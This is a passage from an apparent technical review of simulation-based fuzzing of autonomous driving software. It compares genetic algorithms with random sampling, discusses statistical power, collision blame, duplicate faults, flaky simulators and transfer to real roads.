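| Left turn against crossing traffic | 577 | 355 |
| Crossing or left turn against a left turn from the side | 544 | 327 |
| Right turn against an oncoming left turn | 386 | 322 |
| Right turn against crossing traffic | 377 | 284 |
| Left turn against crossing traffic, three-lane layout | 692 | 543 |
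| Total | 3,249 | 2,482 |

The genetic algorithm produced 31 percent more collisions than random sampling overall, but the difference was not statistically significant in three of the six encounters. Part of the gain came from avoiding invalid scenarios, which made up 25 percent of its runs and 29 percent of the random ones. Among valid runs, the genetic algorithm had a collision rate of 23.9 percent, compared with 19.4 percent for random sampling, a relative increase of 23 percent.

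The genetic algorithm's advantage over random sampling appeared mostly in the last 10 of the 30 generations, when it produced 75 percent more collisions (1,407 to 803). In the first 20, it produced only 10 percent more (1,842 to 1,679). Those 20 generations took 2,000 runs per encounter. That is practical at 13.5 seconds a run, but at DriveFuzz's 150 seconds it would take one simulator about three and a half days. A smaller population might adapt sooner.

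This tests the search method cleanly, but it is weak evidence of how well the method finds faults in driving software, because the parameters included the ego vehicle's own speed and braking strength. The search could therefore cause a collision by making the car brake weakly. Shimanuki and colleagues also observed that the genetic algorithm tended to converge on local maxima, which can reduce the variety of scenarios.

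They list three earlier experiments that allow the same comparison. The largest, by Klück and colleagues in 2023, also included combinatorial testing, which chooses scenarios so that any few parameters, such as two or three, take every combination of their values at least once. Collisions occurred in 30.7 percent of the genetic algorithm's runs, 8.6 percent of the combinatorial runs and 3.7 percent of the random runs. In the second experiment, with 40,000 runs, the rates were 13.3 percent for the genetic algorithm and 3.7 percent for random sampling. The third had only 15 collisions against 8, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

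The genetic algorithm's advantage was about eightfold and nearly fourfold in the two large experiments where random sampling rarely caused a collision. It was only 1.3-fold in the experiment by Shimanuki and colleagues, where random sampling caused a collision in 14 percent of runs. Guidance should help more when failures are rarer, although these experiments differ in many other ways. All of them count collisions, which favours a genetic algorithm because it can produce many near-copies of one crash. Combinatorial testing deliberately spreads out its runs, so it might trail by less if the experiments counted distinct faults.

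### Short searches and irregular behaviour

Many experiments with full driving software are too short to show much benefit from guidance. In the idealised calculation for 33 parameters, random sampling has an 87 percent chance of finding a two-parameter failure in a four-hour search of about 200 runs. It has only a 2 percent chance of finding a four-parameter failure, but 200 runs are usually too few for even perfect guidance to find one. Both methods therefore mostly find simple failures, and their results will look similar even if guidance would do clearly better over several thousand runs.

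Guidance can also fail because of how the software behaves. A fuzzer that follows near misses assumes that making a difficult situation slightly harder brings the car closer to a failure. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call software rational if passing a harder test implies that it would pass the easier ones. They also define determinacy, which means that software able to complete a manoeuvre from some starting state can also complete it from any state along the way. Most of the eight openly available driving programs they tested lacked these properties.

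In AutoFuzz's hidden-pedestrian example, the car hit the pedestrian when the vehicle ahead drove at 3 metres a second, but not at 2 or 4. A search that kept slowing that vehicle down because this seemed more dangerous could miss the speed that causes the collision. Random sampling doesn't assume which direction is worse, so such irregular behaviour harms it less.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

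A fair comparison first requires that every method search the same space of scenarios. If a new fuzzer can add pedestrians, random sampling must be able to add them too, under the same rules for valid positions. Otherwise the comparison measures the benefit of adding pedestrians. Comparisons should also test a tool on the kind of road it was built for. For example, Chen and colleagues compared their fuzzer with AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT only on a straight road. They compared it separately with LeGEND, which starts from accident reports, in scenarios not limited to a straight road.

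A fair comparison also requires that all methods use the same oracles and the same total computing time, including training. Reporting the number of runs as well as the hours would show whether a tool does better because it chooses better scenarios or because it simulates shorter ones. ScenarioFuzz's advantage came partly from shorter simulations, because its map seeds shortened the routes.

The count should include only distinct faults, since a tool can reach a high number by repeating one crash. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) similarly want the failures from a Pareto search, the kind of multi-objective search MOSAT uses, to spread over the whole region where the software fails instead of clustering in one part.

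Random sampling has an advantage in producing varied tests. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) compared ten ways to generate varied test inputs, though not for driving software. A simple hill climber, which keeps any small change that improves the result, did best, but random sampling was "surprisingly effective". The paper warns against blindly choosing a genetic algorithm.

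### Three repeats are not enough

Two searches with the same fuzzer give different results, because the fuzzer makes random choices and the simulator isn't perfectly repeatable. To find out whether one fuzzer is really better than another, testers repeat the searches and apply a statistical test. They often choose a rank test, which uses only the order of the results and doesn't assume they follow a bell curve.

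Suppose two fuzzers each get three searches, and the first finds 19, 20 and 22 faults while the second finds 8, 10 and 12. The test ranks all six results. If the fuzzers were equally good, each of the 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to divide the six ranks between them would be equally likely. The first fuzzer takes the top three ranks in one of these ways, and the second does in another. A two-sided test counts both because either fuzzer could be better. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the fuzzers are equally good, is therefore 2/20 = 0.1.

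With three repeats per fuzzer, p cannot fall below 0.1, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. It would still be 0.1 if the first fuzzer had found a thousand faults in every repeat. The next table shows how this minimum changes with more repeats. The last column pairs every search by one tool with every search by the other, and gives the largest number of pairs the weaker tool can win while p stays at or below 0.05.

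| Searches per tool | Ways to divide the places | Smallest possible p | Pairs the weaker tool may win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 | p < 0.05 is impossible |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 2 of 25 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 23 of 100 |

Kim and colleagues ran each version three times when they evaluated DriveFuzz's feedback, and Chen and colleagues also used three repeats in their comparison with AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT. With so few repeats, neither experiment could have passed this significance test, however effective the better method was. A t-test can give a lower p-value with three results per version, but it assumes that the results follow a bell curve, and three results are too few to check that.

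Five repeats are enough to detect only large differences. Suppose a guided search beats a random one in three quarters of all pairs of runs, which would be a useful improvement. With ten repeats of each search, the test would detect that improvement only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 20 repeats of each, or ten days on one simulator if each run lasts six hours.

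Testing many tools at once makes false positives more likely. Comparing seven tools with random search in six situations takes 42 comparisons. Even if every tool were no better or worse than random search, about two of these comparisons would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so researchers need a stricter threshold or a single main comparison chosen in advance.

### An experiment that could decide the question

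A decisive experiment would use driving software with known faults, so that researchers could count faults instead of failures. They could take software whose faults have been patched, such as the version of Apollo that SafePlanner's developers repaired, and put the faults back one at a time. They could then measure how many runs each method needs to find each fault. A team with no fuzzer of its own should run the searches, after each tool's developers have checked the setup.

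The faults should range from those that need one condition to those that need four or five. Each method would search the same valid scenarios on several types of road, with 20 repeats. If each search made 5,000 runs of 30 seconds, comparing one fuzzer with random sampling on one road would occupy ten simulators for a week. At 150 seconds a run, it would take five weeks.

If each condition is met only within a window a tenth of its parameter's range wide, random sampling would find a four-condition fault in about 39 percent of these searches. If guidance works as intended, the guided fuzzer should find the fault in nearly all of them, but should have little or no advantage over random sampling for faults with one or two conditions. If its advantage doesn't grow with the number of conditions, its feedback is not guiding it towards the faults.

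## Are the failures real, distinct and the software's fault?

To count faults instead of failures, someone has to examine each flagged run to find the cause of the failure. Another road user may have caused the crash, or an earlier run may already have exposed the same fault. Sometimes the simulator malfunctions while the software drives correctly.

### Collisions that no driver could avoid

A search for ever smaller distances tends to end with other vehicles ramming the ego vehicle, as it did when scenoRITA's developers tested AV-Fuzzer.

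Some designers try to prevent such crashes by capping the actors' speeds, as in DriveFuzz. ScenarioFuzz, by Wang and colleagues, limits vehicles to between 3 and 10 metres a second and pedestrians to between 1 and 4. But the software may still be unable to avoid hitting a slow actor. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, starts to brake half a second after a pedestrian enters its lane, and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 21 metres to stop, so if the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, it can't stop in time, however slowly the pedestrian walks.

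Other fuzzers, such as AV-Fuzzer and scenoRITA, assign blame after a crash has happened. Their rules can hide a real software fault. At the bottom of a steep hill, Autoware misclassifies the road ahead as an obstacle and stops immediately. If the car behind runs into it, an oracle that ignores all rear-end collisions discards the run, even though the needless stop caused the crash.

CCTest, one of the methods that Song and colleagues presented to practitioners, avoids most of the argument about blame by calculating the hardest scenarios that a car could still handle safely. It derives positions and speeds from limits such as braking distance and acceleration, then tests the software in those scenarios. In the pedestrian example, the pedestrian would step out when the car is about 22 metres away. A crash at 10 metres would not show a fault in the software, because the car could not stop in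 time, and almost any software would stop at 40 metres. The practitioners rated the method highly valuable because good and bad software differ most near the limit. However, CCTest covers only yielding, merging and junctions with traffic lights. The limit is much harder to calculate in a scene with several actors where the car could also swerve.

### DriveFuzz's contested faults

The choice of rule affects how many of DriveFuzz's discoveries count. Four of the 30 new faults it found in driving software, two in Autoware and two in Behavior Agent, are failures to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind or the side. Kim and colleagues class them as missing features. The LiDAR detects vehicles in every direction, but the planner accounts only for those in front, so the car doesn't accelerate or steer away.

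The argument against counting these crashes as software failures is that the other driver caused them. A vehicle limited to 20 miles an hour can catch up only with an ego vehicle that is slower or stopped. An ego vehicle waiting at a red light may be able to avoid the crash only by running the light.

DriveFuzz's collision oracle doesn't distinguish collisions caused by the software from other collisions. To test the oracle, Kim and colleagues had another vehicle rear-end the ego vehicle 100 times and counted all 100 alarms as correct. This shows that the oracle detects contact, but not that it can detect the software's mistakes.

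None of the four is among the ten faults that developers had confirmed, and leaving them out still leaves 26. The evidence for DriveFuzz's feedback is affected more, because in the experiment that compared DriveFuzz with and without feedback, two of the three underlying faults are contested, including the one that the seed had already exposed. Kim and colleagues don't report how many failures each fault caused.

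They consider the contested faults especially easy to exploit because an attacker can use any approaching vehicle. But someone willing to ram a car can do so whatever software it runs. Behavior Agent changing lanes into a car beside it is a stronger example of an exploitable fault, because the other car can drive lawfully throughout and a careful human driver would have looked before changing lanes.

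### One fault, many crashes

Even failures that are clearly the software's fault may be repeats. AV-Fuzzer's 59 failures fell into only five types. Wang and colleagues sort collisions automatically, using a self-supervised method that needs no human labels to cluster the trajectories of the vehicles and pedestrians involved. It produced 54 categories of collision. They also report 58 faults in the six systems they tested, but this is a separate measure from the number of collision categories.

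A single fault can produce failures in several categories. Behavior Agent checks for obstacles only in its own lane, so it can hit other vehicles when it turns at a junction, enters another lane on a roundabout or changes lanes. The paths differ, but one repair to the lane check might prevent all of these crashes. One category can also contain several faults. Autoware may drive into something directly ahead because its perception missed a small object or because its planner ignored a vehicle that perception had correctly identified, and the paths look much the same in both cases.

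Sorokin and colleagues cluster failures by measurements from the run, such as the smallest distance, the car's speed and its hardest braking. They use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups runs with similar values and treats isolated runs as noise. They set the minimum group size to three failures for Autoware and six for FrenetiX. A kind of failure that occurred only twice therefore couldn't form its own group, even though testers may be looking for rare failures.

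Kim and colleagues traced each failure through the layers of the software by hand, which gets closer to the fault itself. This takes expert time, and two experts may disagree about which layer should have prevented the crash. A repair is more convincing evidence. If correcting one error removes two failures and the car otherwise drives as before, the failures probably shared a cause. SafePlanner's developers made such repairs for four of their 15 causes.

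### Variants that keep the original cause

A repair may fix a failure only in the exact scenario that the developer tested. To catch this, Cao and colleagues developed Bug2Scenario (November 2026), which turns one failure found by DriveFuzz into a family of related tests. Developers can rerun these tests after each change to the software to check whether the failure still occurs.

First, a language model processes the scenario, the oracle's result and the recorded data, and proposes an explanation. Bug2Scenario uses this explanation to build a root-cause pattern with four parts: who and what was involved, how they interacted, which violation followed, and which conditions every variant must keep. In one seed, the ego vehicle collides with an actor in its path, so the variants must keep that conflict. The model then suggests changes, for example to the weather or the actor's speed. Fixed rules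 convert the suggestions into DriveFuzz scenarios, which run with Autoware in CARLA. Finally, reviewers compare the videos and recordings with the pattern.

The pattern is needed because the oracle's label alone is a poor guide for generating variants. When a language model received only a summary of that seed and the label "collision", it produced a variant that ended in a red-light violation instead.

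Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches on 30 failures. Six language models each generated one variant per failure with each approach, and two doctoral students took part in the assessment.

| Result | With root-cause pattern | With summary and label only |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | 180 | 180 |
| An oracle flagged the run | 94 | 87 |
| Same mechanism, clearly confirmed | 65 | 53 |
| Same mechanism, partly confirmed | 34 | 27 |
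| Mechanism not preserved | 81 | 100 |

The lead of 65 to 53 could be due to chance (p = 0.104). If the partly confirmed cases also count, the lead is 99 to 80, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). Both calculations treat the 180 pairs as independent, but the pairs come from only 30 failures, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The result also depends on the reviewers' judgement, and Cao and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed.

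The success rate fell when the original run had broken several rules. With the pattern, reviewers clearly confirmed the mechanism in 62.5 percent of variants when the seed had one violation, 25 percent when it had two and 5.6 percent when it had three. For nine seeds that no model had clearly reproduced, Cao and colleagues gave one model the results of the earlier attempts and let it try again. It reproduced three of them within two more rounds and no others in the two rounds after that. Some of the remaining seeds had contradictory records. One was labelled as a collision, a lane departure and a stuck car, but its run record confirmed only the collision.

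A root-cause pattern describes what happened on the road, not which line of code or module was wrong. Bug2Scenario can therefore help check whether a known failure persists, but two failures with the same pattern may come from different faults.

### Failures that come from the test setup

Three of the 34 faults DriveFuzz found were in CARLA itself: the steering commands it failed to apply, the dead end on its map, and occasional inconsistent results, which made the ego vehicle get stuck or break traffic rules. CARLA's developers confirmed the steering fault and the inconsistency.

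A mismatch between the software and the simulator can distort the results far more. Autoware detects CARLA's traffic lights but fails to find the matching tags that would tell it what they are, so it doesn't respond to them. This can happen at any traffic light, in any weather. Kim and colleagues count it as a logic error in Autoware, while Yang and colleagues attribute such problems to poor compatibility with CARLA. If the problem lies in the connection between the two programs, Autoware might stop correctly in a real car. Without the red-light rule, only 19 of the 169 failing runs that Cao and colleagues recorded would certainly still count as failures.

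CARLA may also create a different scene from the one the fuzzer specified. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that the simulator doesn't record how many pedestrians and vehicles it successfully placed. A run that ends safely may have contained less traffic than the tester intended.

### When the same scenario passes and fails

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated randomly generated scenarios in five combinations of driving software and simulator. The verdict changed between runs in 1 to 74 percent of the scenarios, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. In four of the five combinations, it changed in more than 6 percent of the scenarios for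 at least one requirement. The combination that tested only lane keeping was the most stable.

Two of their examples show why flaky failures are hard to judge. In the first, the ego vehicle stops in time for a cyclist in one run but hits the bicycle in another, and both runs look realistic. In the second, the ego vehicle drives normally in one run, and in another veers off the road for no apparent reason, crosses a car park and crashes into a building. The first crash might reveal a weakness in the software, while the second looks like a simulation error.

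In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 43.6 percent of benchmark scenarios were flaky in CARLA. The benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous event, and the car was driven by TransFuser++, an end-to-end system. Collisions with other vehicles were among the most affected results. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but these tests used a much simpler driver and had no pedestrians.

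One likely cause is the game engine, which runs many calculations in parallel and can't guarantee their order. Tiny initial differences can grow until they determine whether the car crashes. The driving software can contribute too. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of Apollo's failures in the SVL simulator were not fully reproducible, and that Apollo's own behaviour was one of the main reasons. The simulator also became slower and less responsive after running many tests, which is a particular problem for fuzzing.

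Flakiness distorts the search as well as the final count. A genetic algorithm may breed from a scenario because of one unusually bad run, or discard a dangerous one because of one unusually good run. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each scenario once with one that ran each scenario several times and kept the worst result. The second search found between 12 and 888 more failures. Some increase was inevitable, since a scenario counted as failing if any of its runs failed, but the size of the increase shows that comparing fuzzers by failures from single runs is unreliable.

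Confirming failures takes little time, because most runs end safely and don't need repeating. Suppose 1,000 scenarios include ten that always fail and 990 that fail by accident one time in 50. Running each scenario once gives about 30 failures, 20 of them accidental. Repeating those 30 takes 75 minutes at DriveFuzz's 150 seconds a run. All ten reliable failures recur, along with, on average, fewer than one of the accidental ones.

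However, a tester who discards every failure that doesn't recur will lose some real ones. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 percent of tests were flaky and that the researchers left them out of their data. If the software hits the cyclist in one run out of five, a single repeat would miss the failure 80 percent of the time, even though software that did this on a real road would be very dangerous. Reporting how often each scenario fails makes more sense. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky scenarios from a single run, with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.96 in three setups. A tester could use them to decide which scenarios to repeat.

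### Requiring two simulators to agree

Repeating a scenario in the same simulator won't expose an error that the simulator makes every time, but a second simulator that works differently might. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call such a pair "digital siblings". They generated a separate set of roads for each of two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, ran both sets in both simulators, and reported a failure only where the simulators agreed. They tested three lane-keeping neural networks this way.

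They checked the predictions in a digital twin, a simulation built to copy one vehicle, here a 1:16-scale electric model car. The siblings predicted failures in the twin better than either simulator did alone. But the twin is also a simulation, and staying in a lane is much simpler than driving in traffic.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies the idea during the search instead of afterwards. The search prioritizes scenarios that have the same outcome in both simulators, so it is less likely to generate new scenarios from flaky ones.

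Requiring two simulators to agree removes false failures but also some real ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenarios are truly dangerous, and each simulator detects 80 percent of those and wrongly reports a failure in 5 percent of the rest. One simulator alone reports 40 real failures and about 48 false ones. If the simulators' errors are independent, both report the same 32 real failures and only two or three false ones. The errors may not be independent, for example because both simulators model tyres in the same simplified way.

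The loss can be much larger if one simulator leaves out the cause of the failure. In Sorokin and colleagues' 592 paired runs, the simple and the detailed simulator both reported a failure in only about ten scenarios (1.7 percent). Accepting only those would have discarded failures that the simple simulator missed because it supplied perfect information about the surroundings.

### From the simulator to the road

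Two simulators can agree and both be wrong about how a real car would behave. Kim and colleagues did not reproduce DriveFuzz's failures physically, and listed tests with a real autonomous vehicle as future work. The ten confirmations from developers are good evidence of errors in the programs, but they don't show how often a real car would crash as a result. The AV-Fuzzer paper matches one type of failure to a real accident, which makes that scenario plausible, but the real car may have crashed for a different reason.

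Kim and colleagues describe work by Fremont and colleagues that uses formal methods to generate test cases for a real track, and is less concerned with finding as many faults as possible. This approach could be combined with fuzzing, because a fuzzer can produce far more failures than anyone has time to stage on a track, and a formal method could help choose among them.

Outsiders can't easily check large companies' simulators. Biagiola and colleagues name Waymo's Simulation City and Wayve's Infinity Simulator as examples of digital twins. A digital twin can take up to five years to develop, and companies are reluctant to disclose the details because the twin gives them a competitive advantage. Academic fuzzing experiments therefore mostly use open-source driving software and general-purpose simulators, so their failure rates can't be applied directly to commercial robotaxis.

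### What practitioners make of the failures

The 21 practitioners in Song and colleagues' review (May 2026) shared many of these concerns. The question of how to check a simulator's credibility and manage its differences from reality scored 4.2 out of 5, behind only the two questions about end-to-end driving.

They were most sceptical of methods that search only for requirement violations, such as speeding. They found the resulting scenarios hard to interpret and wanted more constraints to keep them plausible. They also doubted that tiny changes to individual pixels represent anything a real camera would record. But they took seriously an experiment in which patterned clothing on a pedestrian misled an end-to-end driving system, because they had seen a related problem in practice, when their own systems partly or completely missed pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background.

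The practitioners found AutoFuzz promising but hard to use with their recorded driving logs. They were more enthusiastic about EpiTESTER, a genetic algorithm that uses a neural network to identify the less important parameters and temporarily holds them fixed. They thought it could help them manage their growing scenario database. They were still unsure how most published methods handle high-dimensional spaces, and asked for a common framework for comparing the methods.

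These are opinions from one car maker, based on presentations of the papers and not on trials of the tools. They are still useful evidence about whether companies would adopt the tools. A company has to investigate every failure a fuzzer reports, so a tool that reports fewer but more believable failures may be more useful to it than one that reports more.

### Checking a random sample

Checking a random sample of failures from several fuzzers could show what share are real, distinct and the software's fault. Researchers usually describe their most interesting failures in detail, and these are unlikely to be typical.

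Suppose an independent team draws 100 failures and repeats each one 20 times. At 150 seconds a run, this would take four simulators about 21 hours, and it would give a failure rate for each scenario instead of a single pass or fail. To check whether the software was at fault, the team could replace it with a careful reference driver that has exact information about the traffic. If the reference driver doesn't crash, the crash was avoidable. If it does, an expert would have to judge whether any other response could have prevented the crash. Developers could then repair the suspected faults one at a time and rerun the whole sample after each repair to see which failures disappear together.

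The last step is a track test with soft dummy vehicles and pedestrians. The team would stage 40 of the failures and, for comparison, 40 similar scenarios that the software had passed in simulation. If 30 of the 40 failures recurred, the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track would probably lie between 60 and 86 percent. If the car also failed in 30 of the passed scenarios, the simulator's results would not help predict which situations are dangerous.
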